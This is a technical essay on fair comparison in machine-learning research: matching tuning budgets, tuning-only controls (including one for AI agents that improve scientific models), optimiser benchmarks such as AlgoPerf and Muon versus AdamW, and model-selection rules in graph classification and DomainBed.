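"The same amount of tuning" can mean the same number of trials, the same amount of computation or the same amount of human work. The same number of trials takes the same amount of computation only when both methods take equally long to train.

In the film-review experiment, one run took 1.56 seconds for logistic regression and 39 seconds for the neural network. After 16 runs each, the neural network was ahead, with an expected accuracy of 39.5%. But its 16 runs took more than ten minutes, enough time for 400 runs of logistic regression, which reached 39.8% within 50 runs. Given equal time, logistic regression would probably have been ahead.

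The results differ more clearly in two other experiments, which compared GloVe with ELMo. GloVe represents each word by a fixed list of numbers, while ELMo computes the list from the whole sentence and is much slower. Tang and colleagues found that a sentiment classifier was more accurate with ELMo than with GloVe at every number of trials. Dodge and colleagues used a different classifier on the same dataset and measured the budget in time instead of trials. One run took 27 minutes with GloVe and 114 minutes with ELMo, so a researcher could try four configurations with GloVe in the time one took with ELMo. GloVe was better for budgets under two hours, and ELMo was better from about six hours to a day. With ten days, it was best to train ELMo further on the task.

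Computation is also an ambiguous measure, because logistic regression ran on an ordinary processor and the neural network on a graphics card, and a second on one is not equivalent to a second on the other. *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues, 2025), a set of guidelines from researchers who study automatic tuning, recommends choosing between elapsed time, processor time and the number of arithmetic operations according to the research question. Elapsed time favours methods that run well on many processors at once, an advantage that a count of operations ignores. Authors who record the duration of every trial can plot their results against both the number of trials and time without running more experiments.

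Human effort is much harder to equalise. Lucic and colleagues acknowledged that giving every model the same number of trials favours those with few hyperparameters, because a random search covers a smaller space more thoroughly. They considered this fair, since anyone who uses the models faces the same difficulty. Equalising trials also does not account for the experience researchers draw on to choose a good search range, and Dodge and colleagues doubted that anyone can measure how much that experience has narrowed the search.

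For their second search, Lucic and colleagues used the wide search on Fashion-MNIST to pick narrower ranges by hand, then gave each model 50 configurations from those ranges on every dataset. The ranges carried over well for the non-saturating GAN but less well for WGAN. The non-saturating GAN therefore benefited more from the manual narrowing, even though both models had the same number of trials and the same kind of human attention.

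Researchers can at least count their own informal runs. If they made 200 runs while developing a method and then ran a 50-trial search in the ranges that had worked, the method has had about 250 trials of tuning. A baseline with a 50-trial search has had less tuning, even though the two searches are the same size, unless its ranges reflect similar experience.

### One shared configuration, or the best for each method

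Two methods can also have the same number of trials but benefit from them unequally. *When do complex-valued neural networks help?* (Kumar, 2026) compared networks that calculate with complex numbers with ordinary networks that receive the same information as separate real numbers. A single complex number can represent both the strength and the phase of a radio wave. The networks had to recognise which of three schemes a transmitter had used to encode data. Kumar tried the same 16 configurations with six seeds for every family of networks.

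Kumar then applied two selection rules. Under the shared-trial rule, all networks use the configuration that gave the complex network its best validation score. Under the per-family rule, each family uses its own best configuration.

| Selection rule | Complex network | Best ordinary network | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared trial | 72.9% | 50.0% | 22.9 points |
| Per family | 72.9% | 70.5% | 2.5 points |

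About nine-tenths of the gap disappears when the ordinary networks can use their own settings. Kumar traced the larger gap to a learning rate of about 0.024. At that rate, in three of the nine runs Kumar examined in detail, the first update was so large that the ordinary network stopped learning and ended up guessing. In a further test on synthetic signals, cutting the learning rate to a tenth reduced failed runs from four out of nine to none.

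The ordinary networks' scores also depended on the complex network's activation function. Kumar repeated the shared-trial comparison with five activation functions in the complex network and left the ordinary networks unchanged. The best ordinary network's score ranged from 47% to 70%, because its configuration was selected using the complex network, and each activation function led to a different configuration.

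Kumar considers both rules legitimate, describing the per-family rule as an estimate of each family's best performance and the shared-trial rule as a test of robustness to a common setting. The first description is right, but the shared-trial rule is a poor test of robustness because it compares all the networks at the configuration that is best for the complex network. If the configuration had been chosen to suit an ordinary network instead, the gap might have been small or even reversed. A fairer test would compare the families' average scores over all 16 configurations, or their curves of expected score against budget.

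The shared-trial rule can amount to tuning only one method, as can using a single learning rate for every metric-learning loss. The rule is appealing because it holds everything fixed except the type of network, which looks like good experimental control.

### Giving the baseline the whole budget

Researchers have usually run discarded versions of a new method before its final search, and each of those runs was a chance to find better settings. A tuning-only control accounts for this by giving the baseline the entire budget used to develop the new method and changing only the baseline's hyperparameters. The baseline's gain is the part of the improvement that tuning alone can explain.

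Eimer and colleagues recommend a similar control for research on tuning algorithms. They suggest comparing a new algorithm with random search given two, four or ten times the resources, since anyone can speed up random search by running it on more machines.

AI agents that improve machine-learning models clearly need such a control, because they can run experiments for hours and much of their work is tuning. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents the best published models for 20 scientific benchmarks. Each agent had 12 hours and eight graphics processors to improve a model, and a second agent scored the result on test data that the first had never seen. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved an average relative improvement of 10.4%.

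For the control, the same agent had the same time and hardware on six of the benchmarks. It could tune the existing hyperparameters with random search and Bayesian optimisation, but could not change the loss, the architecture or any other part of the model's structure. The table shows relative improvements in per cent, and its last column shows whether the scientists who published each baseline had tuned it.

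| Benchmark | Unrestricted agent (average of four runs) | Tuning only | Baseline already tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAT (astronomical events) | 0.5 | 0.2 | Yes |
| DART-Eval (DNA activity) | 6.1 | 2.7 | No |
| TIDMAD (dark-matter signals) | 7.5 | 3.5 | No |
| CheMixHub (chemical mixtures) | 11.6 | 1.4 | Yes |
| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | 45.9 | 4.3 | Yes |
| PFDelta (electricity grids) | 47.9 | 4.6 | Yes |

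Tuning recovered a little under half of the gain on DART-Eval and TIDMAD, and about a tenth on CheMixHub, Mars-Bench and PFDelta. On ATAT the gain was too small and variable to estimate tuning's share, and one of the four unrestricted runs did worse than tuning alone. DART-Eval and TIDMAD are the only two of the six benchmarks whose baselines had fixed, untuned settings. Six benchmarks are too few to establish a pattern, but these results are what one would expect if tuning helps most when the baseline hasn't already been tuned.

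The control rules out tuning as the main source of the largest gains, but it does not show that the agent had new ideas. On Mars-Bench, the agent nearly doubled the score on one of the two tasks by replacing one well-known object detector with another. Zhong and colleagues attribute most of the improvements to familiar engineering rather than scientific insight. PFDelta is a partial exception, because the agent rewrote the training objective around the physical error that the benchmark measures. It found this change in only two of the four runs, but even the worst run improved the score by 29.4%, far more than tuning did.

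Zhong and colleagues' tuning-only column gives one figure per benchmark, with no measure of how much it would vary. The search also covered only the hyperparameters in each baseline's configuration. If these had included the choice of detector, tuning would have recovered much more on Mars-Bench.

### When each run is expensive

A common objection is that equal tuning takes too much computation for large models. Even the GAN studies, which used small images, each took six or seven years of processor time, and many researchers cannot tune one large network thoroughly, let alone several.

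Equal tuning need not take more compute than unequal tuning. Suppose an author has enough compute for 21 training runs and would normally use 20 on the new method and one on the baseline. For the identical methods described earlier, that split gives the new method an average lead of 3.7 points. Ten runs each would take one fewer run in total and produce no lead on average. The new method's reported score would also fall by about 0.6 points, which may be the real reason authors dislike equal tuning.

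Small, equal tuning budgets are fair but give imprecise comparisons. With one run each, the two identical methods would differ by more than 2.8 points about a third of the time. An author with a small budget should claim only large differences, and only for that budget.

Unequal budgets can also give a valid result if the baseline has the larger one. Dodge and colleagues point out that when a model with a small budget beats one with a large budget, tuning the first model more would not change the conclusion. Their example is the LSTM that Melis and colleagues tuned with 1,500 trials. If a new language model beats that LSTM after only 50 trials, that is good evidence for the new model. If it loses, the result is inconclusive, because more tuning might have helped. Authors who are short of computation should therefore tune the baseline more than their own model, though they usually do the opposite.

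Searches that take less compute also help. Eimer and colleagues describe tuning methods that use results from partly trained models, so a researcher can abandon bad configurations early. This is fair only if early scores are about equally informative for both methods, because a method that starts slowly and finishes well could lose its best configurations. Researchers can also tune both methods on a smaller network or dataset and reuse the settings, but those settings can favor one method, just as the GAN ranges suited one model better than another. They can check whether the settings still suit both methods by doing a few extra runs of each at full size, with learning rates above and below the chosen one.

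Sometimes only the developer of a baseline model can afford to train it, so outside researchers cannot retune it. Comparing against it can then show which finished system scores higher, but cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the tuning.

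## Whether the tuning procedure is part of the algorithm

*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) argues that tuning is part of the training algorithm, whereas giving two methods equal tuning treats it as separate. The paper describes most training algorithms in deep learning as only templates, because nobody can run one without first choosing a learning rate and other hyperparameters. Those choices come from a tuning protocol, and different protocols give different results. On this view, researchers can compare only complete procedures, each consisting of a template and a tuning protocol, so the same template with two different search spaces counts as two algorithms.

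The protocol would matter less if each template had one configuration that worked everywhere. Dahl and colleagues looked for one by trying 100 configurations of each of four templates on eight training problems. They computed

Φ = min over h of max over w of |s(w, h) − s*(w)| / s*(w)

where s(w, h) is the validation score of configuration h on problem w, and s*(w) is the best score that any of the 100 reached on that problem. Φ is the worst relative loss from using one configuration everywhere, for the configuration where that loss is smallest. It ranged from 17% to 24%, so every template needed separate tuning for at least some problems.

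### How Adam can imitate momentum

Optimisers such as SGD and Adam, which Cooper and colleagues compared, are a good test of this view because a few lines of algebra define each template. Let w be one weight and g its gradient, which measures how steeply the loss rises as w increases. SGD moves the weight against the gradient:

w ← w − ηg

Momentum adds up past gradients, with older ones counting for less:

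u ← γu + g, then w ← w − ηu

Adam first updates m and v, its running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g and v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Adam then subtracts αm / (√v + ε) from the weight. This formula omits a correction that matters mainly in the first steps. Here η and α are learning rates, and γ, β₁ and β₂ control how long past gradients affect the updates. Because Adam divides by √v, weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones.

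Momentum with γ = 0 is exactly SGD. Adam can also come as close to momentum as one likes. Setting β₁ = γ and α = εη / (1 − γ) turns Adam's step into

η · [m / (1 − γ)] / (1 + √v/ε)

As ε grows, √v/ε approaches zero and the step approaches ηm / (1 − γ). Since m is (1 − γ) times momentum's u, this limit equals momentum's step, ηu.

Suppose two weights have steady gradients of 2 and 0.01. Momentum with η = 0.01 and γ = 0.9 eventually takes steps of 0.2 and 0.001. Adam with α = 0.001 and a tiny ε moves both weights by 0.001 per step. With ε = 1,000 and α = 100, Adam's steps are 0.1996 and 0.001, almost the same as momentum's.

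### When one optimiser contains another

*On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue and colleagues, 2019) argues that if one optimiser contains another as a special case, enough tuning should make the general one at least as good. The argument holds only if the search includes the settings that produce the special case. Adam with ε fixed at its usual 10⁻⁸ does not include the momentum optimiser as a special case, so Choi and colleagues treated Adam with fixed ε and Adam with tuned ε as different optimisers.

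An optimiser that contains another as a special case can match it in principle, but the necessary settings might be too hard to find in practice. Choi and colleagues tuned six optimisers on four problems, with 50 or 100 trials each and a separate search space for every optimiser. No optimiser did worse than one it contains, within the error bars. On one image problem, all six performed about equally. On a language model, Adam reached the target error in 60% of the steps that momentum needed.

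Choi and colleagues then repeated experiments from two papers that had ranked Adam below simpler optimisers. The first, a 2019 benchmark, had tuned only the learning rate, and with that search Adam did worse than momentum on a set of photographs in 100 classes. When they tuned all the optimisers' hyperparameters and the learning-rate schedule, Adam came first, momentum second and SGD third. The second paper contained the 2017 experiment that Cooper and colleagues also revisited. Adam's disadvantage in that experiment disappeared once the search covered ε and momentum's γ.

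That last result is weaker evidence for Adam than it seems. The final search range for ε was 10⁶ to 10¹⁰, where Adam is practically equivalent to momentum, so a tie is expected. The tie shows that Adam's update rule is flexible, but not that dividing by √v helps. The language-model result is better evidence for the division, because Adam would not have been faster than momentum if it had merely imitated it.

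"Enough tuning" is also hard to achieve. Dahl and colleagues tuned AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step, using a narrow search space and a broad one that contained it. The broad space could do no worse with unlimited trials, but with 20 trials the narrow space gave better results on all eight problems. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 network, for example, the median error was 23.3% with the narrow space and 24.3% with the broad one. Choi and colleagues had avoided this problem by running preliminary searches to choose their ranges, but acknowledged that the effort behind such choices is hard to quantify.

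### AlgoPerf: a contest between complete procedures

Dahl and colleagues designed AlgoPerf, a benchmark in which every entry must be a complete procedure. Entrants choose the update rule, regularisation, batch size and data sampling method, but cannot change the networks. Each of the eight main workloads has a fixed dataset, network, loss and target score. The workloads cover image classification, speech recognition, translation, medical imaging, molecules and advertising clicks. An entry's result on each workload is the time it takes to reach the target validation score on standard hardware.

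There are two sets of rules, one for external tuning and one for self-tuning. For external tuning, entrants submit one search space for all workloads. The organisers draw five configurations from it and count only the time of the fastest. They repeat this with five seeds and take the median. Self-tuning entries get no outside help, so any tuning they do counts towards their time, but their time limit is three times as long.

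To combine the workloads, the organisers compute a performance profile:

p(τ) = the share of workloads on which the entry's time is at most τ times the fastest entry's

Suppose the fastest time on each of two workloads is 10 hours, and an entry takes 10 hours on one and 15 on the other. The entry matches the fastest time on one workload and is within 1.5 times the fastest on both, so p(1) = 50% and p(1.5) = 100%. The benchmark score is the normalised area under the curve p. Missing a target counts as an infinite time, so both slow runs and missed targets lower the score.

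The first competition drew 18 entries from 10 teams, and Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) analysed the results in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*. Distributed Shampoo won the external-tuning track. It rescales gradients with matrices that account for how the gradients of different weights vary together, which Adam does not do. It trained about 28% faster on average than the baseline, tuned NAdamW, a variant of AdamW. It won because it did reasonably well on nearly all the workloads, although it was the fastest entry on only two of the eight and took more than twice as long as the fastest on translation.

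Schedule-Free AdamW, which doesn't use the usual schedule for lowering the learning rate, was the only entry in the self-tuning track to beat the baseline, by about 8%. The organisers also rescored it under the external-tuning rules, where it would have come eighth, well behind the version of Schedule-Free AdamW submitted to that track with a search space. This supports treating one template with two tuning protocols as two algorithms.

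### Methods meant to need no tuning

If an algorithm worked everywhere without tuning, there would be no need to decide whether tuning is part of it. Several optimisers are meant to remove part of the tuning by setting their own learning rate. *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* (Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues, 2025) tested them on the AlgoPerf workloads, using the default settings from papers and public code. Only one method reached any target, and it did so on a single workload.

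The team then searched for better defaults, trying 200 configurations of each promising method at each of three training lengths to find one that did well across all the workloads. AdamW and NAdamW got the same search. Of the two best methods without a learning rate, Prodigy now reached five of the eight targets and Mechanic reached four. Their benchmark scores were 0.477 and 0.469, against 0.498 for AdamW and 0.480 for NAdamW.

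These differences are too small to rank the methods, since AdamW's score alone was 0.498, 0.242 or 0.276 depending on whether its learning rate fell to zero after 33%, 50% or 66% of the maximum number of steps. The result is still disappointing for Prodigy and Mechanic, because having one fewer hyperparameter to search gave them no visible advantage. They also left the user one important choice, the planned training length. The search for defaults used the same eight workloads as the final scores, so it is unclear how well any of the defaults would work on a new problem.

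Good defaults would save users a lot of work, but somebody has to find them. The poor results with the published defaults show that defaults are as much a part of the method as the update rule is.

### Eleven optimisers for language models

Faster optimisers would save the most money in pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model on a large body of text. Papers had claimed that new optimisers made this stage 1.4 to 2 times as fast as it was with AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten other optimisers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The amount of training data ranged from one to eight times the usual recommendation of about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter.

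The team could not afford a full search at every size, so they tuned in stages. On six combinations of model size and data, they varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003, and continued until nothing helped. On six more combinations, they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted with scale. For the largest models they predicted the best values with a fitted formula:

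h(N, D) = aN⁻ᴬD⁻ᴮ + b

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, and the other letters are fitted constants. As a check, they ran a full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best.

They measured speedup by the amount of data needed to reach the same loss. If AdamW needs 14 billion tokens and another optimiser needs 10 billion, the other optimiser's speedup is 1.4.

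Much of the claimed progress came from comparing new optimisers with a poorly tuned baseline. In a widely copied AdamW recipe, changing only the learning rate made the training of a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast, a gain as large as those claimed for many new optimisers. No optimiser tested was more than 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW. The best were matrix-based methods such as Muon and SOAP. Muon treats each layer's momentum as a matrix and adjusts it so that no single direction dominates the update. It was about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on the smaller models, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters.

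A speedup of 1.1 in data may not save any time, because matrix-based optimisers need more computation per step. An overhead of 10%, which Wen and colleagues give as the upper limit for good implementations, would cancel the speedup. At the largest model size, Muon also did no better than AdamW on ten language tests, averaging 67.0% against 67.2%.

The tuning was much more careful than usual, but it varied one hyperparameter at a time. This can miss good combinations when hyperparameters interact, as learning rate and weight decay are known to do. The team also checked the predicted settings at 1.2 billion parameters only for AdamW, so part of Muon's decline could come from less accurate predictions of its best settings.

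### Why early checkpoints misled

Some earlier papers compared optimisers partway through training. This is unreliable because most runs lower the learning rate gradually, and a model improves a great deal as the rate falls. A checkpoint from the middle of a long run is therefore worse than the model the same optimiser would have produced in a run planned to end there.

Dahl and colleagues trained an ImageNet network with AdamW for 186,666 steps and again for 233,333 steps, with the same hyperparameters apart from the planned length. The final median errors were 22.7% and 22.6%. But the longer run progressed more slowly, because its learning rate was still high when the shorter run's had nearly reached zero. Someone who compared the two curves without knowing the schedules could easily have concluded that the shorter run used a faster optimiser.

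The ranking of optimisers can also change during training. Wen and colleagues found that loss curves could cross several times as the learning rate fell, and that some settings, such as certain values of weight decay, gave quick early gains and then stalled. They recommended comparing only the final models, each from a run tuned for its full length.

### Larger models and bigger gains in 2026

Wen and colleagues predicted from their fitted trends that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. But Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW in the later, larger experiments in NVIDIA's report *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026). The models were trained on trillions of tokens, and the largest had 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active for any one token. Muon and SOAP also kept working well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW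 got worse.

This is good evidence that the advantage does not vanish with size, at least when batches are large. It is weaker evidence about how big the advantage is, because the team transferred learning rates between optimisers by matching the typical size of their updates. That is sensible when each run uses so much compute, but the update size that suits one optimiser may not suit another. In the earlier study, the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW, although the two optimisers are similar in design.

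Another possibility is that Muon's gains shrank because of how it was combined with weight decay. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) replaced weight decay with Hyperball, a rule that holds the overall size of each weight matrix and each update constant. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball had a speedup of 20% to 30% over AdamW, compared with about 10% for ordinary Muon, and the advantage grew with longer training. It also reached a lower loss than AdamW in a run with 8 billion parameters, but this is weaker evidence because the team chose the settings for both by hand. Hyperball also made tuning easier, because the best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 across a wide range of network widths and depths, instead of 2 to 4.

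*Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) tests a smaller change to Muon, which weakens weight decay as the learning rate falls. It compares this variant with constant decay, first at one shared setting and then after tuning both, to show how much of such a gain can come from tuning. The gaps below are in bits per byte, a measure of prediction error on text.

| Active parameters | Gap at the shared setting | Gap after tuning both | Share remaining |
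|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 | 10% |
| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 | 13% |
| 15.0 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 | 21% |

The shared setting applied too much decay for both versions. The variant applies only about 73% as much decay over a whole run, so the excess harmed it less. At the smallest size, a fuller search reduced the gap further, to 0.0026, and the saving in computation fell from a factor of 1.52 to 1.03. The variant still did better on all four seeds, so the small remaining advantage is probably real. It is less certain that the advantage grows with size, because the two larger sizes had one seed each and some of their best settings lay outside the range searched. The models were also tiny by current standards.

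The winner can also depend on what researchers measure. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) tested small models and found that Muon beat AdamW in every main comparison with equal data. Measured by training time, Muon led on images and AdamW led on language. Muon also lost more from a lack of tuning. With one randomly chosen configuration, its expected shortfall from the best result was 13.7%, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compared models after fine-tuning, a second round of training for a particular task. With enough pretraining data, the models pretrained with AdamW performed better.

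### Whether bundling hides the better update rule

The main objection to comparing complete procedures is that the comparison does not show which update rule is better. Distributed Shampoo may have won AlgoPerf because of its preconditioning matrices, or because its team chose a good search space for five trials. Hooker made the same complaint about contests between finished programs. The objection is fair, since the AdamW results show that the same update rule can perform clearly differently with a narrow search space than with a broad one. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues themselves say that the competition shows how well algorithms perform and that explaining why takes further analysis.

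Separating the rule from its tuning is harder than the objection suggests. Comparing the best results that each rule can reach with unlimited tuning favours general rules by construction. Adam can be tuned to imitate momentum, so it could never lose to momentum, even on problems where it offered no other benefit. With limited tuning, the result again depends on the search space.

Dahl and colleagues compared two optimizers, Nesterov momentum and AdamW, on a standard image network. Nesterov had a test error of 3.8%, and AdamW had 4.1%. After a small change to the network's last block, Nesterov's error rose to 7.3%, while AdamW's was 4.2%. Adding warmup (raising the learning rate gradually over the first 1,000 steps) brought Nesterov back to 3.8%. Which optimizer is better on the changed network therefore depends on whether warmup counts as part of Nesterov.

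Researchers can still learn about update rules by testing each rule with several protocols. For instance, they could run Shampoo and NAdamW with the same schedules and forms of weight decay, tuning every combination separately. If Shampoo won under all of them, its update rule would be the likely reason, but if it won under only one, the reason would be the combination of rule and protocol. This takes many more runs than a contest, so it makes sense to use contests to find the promising procedures and test only those this way.

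For someone who just wants to train a network, the complete procedure is the right thing to compare, but few papers provide one. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues recommend that every paper on a new training algorithm include a search space and a tuning protocol, preferably one that adapts to the user's budget. An author could, for example, publish one search space for five trials and a wider one for fifty. Other researchers could then test the method as its inventor intended, without guessing how to tune it fairly.

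## Using one rule to select the final model

A search over 20 configurations that saves 50 checkpoints per run produces 1,000 trained networks, and the paper usually reports one of them. Suppose accuracy in a typical run peaks at 84% halfway through training and falls to 81% by the end. A researcher who picks the new method's checkpoint by validation score but uses the baseline's last checkpoint will report a three-point lead even if the two methods are identical.

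Using the same selection rule for every method removes this advantage. Choosing that rule is fairly simple when the validation data resemble the test data. It is much harder when a model must handle a kind of data absent from training, because researchers then disagree about what the rule should be.

### Graph classification: validation and test data from one source

Errica, Podda and colleagues (2019), in *A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification*, studied networks that classify whole graphs, such as molecules made of atoms and bonds. They first checked how models had been selected and scored in the papers on four popular networks. The GIN paper reported accuracy on the same validation data used to tune the model. For DiffPool and ECC, it was unclear whether the scores came from validation or test data. The DGCNN paper averaged scores over ten repetitions of the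 whole evaluation for its own network but not for the competing ones.

Validation accuracy usually overestimates accuracy on new data, because the winning configuration scored highest partly by luck on the validation examples. When Errica and colleagues reran the networks, average validation accuracy was never below average test accuracy. Comparing one method's validation score with another's test score therefore favors the first method.

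For the rerun, they put four of these networks and a fifth, GraphSAGE, through the same procedure:

1. Divide the dataset into ten parts with equal class proportions, and let each part serve once as the test set.
2. Split the other nine parts into 90% training and 10% validation data. Train every configuration in the grid and keep the one that does best on the validation data.
3. Train that configuration three more times, holding out a random tenth of the data to decide when to stop, and average the three test scores.
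4. Average the results over the ten test sets.

For the largest grid, with 72 configurations, this takes 10 × (72 + 3) = 750 runs for one network on one dataset. The smallest grid had 32 configurations, and the whole study took more than 47,000 runs on nine datasets. Each of the ten rounds may select a different configuration, so the final score measures the network together with its grid and selection rule, not one trained model.

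Errica and colleagues also added baselines that ignore the graph's structure. For most of the chemical datasets, the baseline counts the atoms of each type and passes the counts to a small ordinary network, so it has no information about how the atoms are connected. The table shows test accuracy in per cent on the four chemical datasets.

| Dataset | Baseline without structure | Best graph network |
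|---|---|---|
| D&D | 78.4 | 76.6 (DGCNN) |
| PROTEINS | 75.8 | 73.7 (DiffPool) |
| ENZYMES | 65.2 | 59.6 (GIN) |
| NCI1 | 69.8 | 80.0 (GIN) |

The baseline beat all five graph networks on three datasets. But its leads on D&D and PROTEINS were only about two points, and its scores varied by about four points between test sets, so those two results are closer to ties. On NCI1 the baseline lost by ten points, which is good evidence that the graph networks use structure there. Errica and colleagues concluded that small gains on the other three datasets deserve little weight until graph networks clearly beat the baseline.

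The input data also mattered. On a dataset of film collaborations, giving every model the number of links each person has raised the baseline from 50.7% to 70.8%, while GraphSAGE, the best model without that information, fell from 69.9% to 68.8%. A shared selection rule would not have made the comparison fair if only some of the models had received the link counts.

### DomainBed: three rules for an unfamiliar kind of data

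In domain generalisation, a model has to work on a kind of data, called a domain, that was not in its training data. The dataset PACS, for example, has four domains: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes of object. Researchers train on three of the domains and test on the fourth. They have no validation data from the test domain, so they can't simply pick the model with the highest validation accuracy.

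Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, found that earlier papers had used selection rules whose behaviour nobody had studied well, or had not described a rule at all. Some authors might therefore have tuned on the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released DomainBed, a software testbed that runs every algorithm under the same conditions with three selection rules. If sketches are the test domain, the rules work as follows:

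- Training-domain validation holds out 20% of the photographs, paintings and cartoons, pools them, and picks the model with the highest accuracy on the pool. This assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation trains three models per configuration, each without one of the training domains, and scores each model on the domain it missed. The researcher retrains the configuration with the best average on all three domains. This assumes that the training and test domains come from one common population of domains, so that coping with one unfamiliar domain predicts coping with another.
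- Test-domain validation, also called oracle selection, picks the model that does best on held-out sketches. This assumes that the researcher already has labelled examples from the test domain.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark, since the test domain is supposed to be unknown. They included it to show what an algorithm could do with ideal tuning, but allowed only 20 evaluations on the test domain per algorithm, one for the last checkpoint of each configuration. Oracle scores can therefore be too high, because selection uses test data, or too low, because there are fewer models to choose from.

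### Nine algorithms under equal conditions

The July 2020 version of DomainBed compares nine algorithms on seven image datasets. The baseline is empirical risk minimisation, or plain training, which minimises the average error over all training images without making special use of domains. The other eight try to exploit the differences between domains. CORAL, for example, pushes the network towards internal features that have the same mean and covariance in every domain.

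Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random configurations of every algorithm for each test domain. They ran the entire study three times, with new configurations, initial weights and data splits each time, so their error bars include variation from the random search. The seven datasets have 31 domains in total, so testing nine algorithms on each domain required training 9 × 31 × 20 × 3 = 16,740 networks. The extra networks for leave-one-domain-out cross-validation brought the total to 45,900.

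| Selection rule | Plain training | Best other algorithm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) | 0.2 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 64.7 (MMD) | 0.9 |
| Oracle selection | 68.9 | 69.4 (MMD) | 0.5 |

Under every rule, no algorithm beat plain training by more than one point in average accuracy over the seven datasets. The algorithms did perform differently on individual datasets, however. With training-domain validation, Mixup beat plain training by 1.5 points on Office-Home (pictures of everyday objects), while DRO trailed plain training by 7.5 points on DomainNet, the largest dataset.

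Plain training also beat the best published averages on four datasets, including PACS (85.7% to 84.5%). This is weaker evidence, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used strong data augmentation and a larger network than most earlier papers did. They said the result does not refute earlier work, since some competing methods might improve with the same techniques.

The averages also make leave-one-domain-out validation look worse than it usually was. Plain training scored 3.2 points lower with it than with training-domain validation, but the Colored MNIST dataset alone accounted for about 2.5 of those points.

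### Colored MNIST: two rules, two winners

Colored MNIST shows how the selection rule can determine which algorithm wins. The model has to sort images of handwritten digits, each in one of two colours, into two classes. The digit's shape indicates the right class for 75% of the images in every domain, while the colour does so for 10%, 20% or 90%, depending on the domain.

Suppose the 90% domain is the test domain. In the two training domains, a model that reads the colour backwards is right 90% and 80% of the time, or 85% on average, while a model that uses shape is right only 75% of the time. In the test domain, the colour model is right 10% of the time and the shape model still 75%. Training-domain validation therefore chooses the colour model even if the search has also produced a shape model. Leave-one-domain-out validation also chooses the colour model, because reading the colour backwards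 works equally well on a training domain that is held out for validation.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is designed for this kind of problem. It searches for features from which the same final classifier works best in every training domain. Shape meets this condition, but colour does not because its reliability changes between domains. The table gives accuracy for each test domain.

| Selection rule | Algorithm | 10% domain | 20% domain | 90% domain | Average |
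|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | Plain training | 72.7 | 73.2 | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| Training domains | IRM | 72.0 | 73.2 | 10.1 | 51.8 |
| Oracle | Plain training | 72.3 | 73.1 | 30.0 | 58.5 |
| Oracle | IRM | 72.7 | 72.8 | 65.2 | 70.2 |

The scores of 52.0% and 51.8% indicate that IRM offers no benefit on this task to someone who has no labelled data from the test domain and selects models on the training domains. They do not show that IRM cannot learn shape, because the selection rule would reject a model that had learned it.

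The scores of 58.5% and 70.2% show that some configurations of IRM largely ignore colour, and that plain training is much worse at this. This helps a researcher decide whether the idea deserves more work. But the scores do not show that anyone could find those configurations without labels from the test domain, and someone who had such labels could also train on them.

A paper that compared IRM's oracle score with plain training's ordinary score would report a gain of 18.2 points, which mixes two effects:

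70.2 − 52.0 = (70.2 − 58.5) + (58.5 − 52.0)

The first bracket, 11.7 points, is IRM's advantage when both algorithms use oracle selection. The second, 6.5 points, is plain training's gain from changing the selection rule alone. IRM's advantage was also specific to this dataset. With oracle selection, it trailed plain training on five of the other six.

Another reason leave-one-domain-out did badly on Colored MNIST is that each trial model learns from only one of the two training domains, where colour predicts the label better than shape does. If the 10% domain is the test domain, the trial models learn colour in the 20% or 90% domain and then fail on the other, where colour indicates the opposite label. A configuration that learns almost nothing gets about 50% and can be selected. This is probably why plain training's accuracy on the 10% domain fell from 72.7% to 46.0% under this rule.

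### Whether each algorithm should bring its own rule

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz applied the same three selection rules to every algorithm, but their first recommendation is that each algorithm should come with its own. They argue that choosing hyperparameters for an unknown domain requires an assumption about how that domain relates to the training data, and that different algorithms make different assumptions. An algorithm without a selection rule is therefore incomplete. For example, training-domain validation on Colored MNIST rewards the reliance on colour that IRM is meant to prevent. Dahl and colleagues made a similar argument when they treated tuning as part of an optimiser.

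If a new algorithm and its baseline use different rules to select the final model, a reader cannot tell whether the algorithm or the rule produced the gain. Researchers can usually find out by testing both algorithms with both rules. When a rule relies on something that only one algorithm computes, such as a special term in its loss, they can only compare each algorithm together with its own rule.

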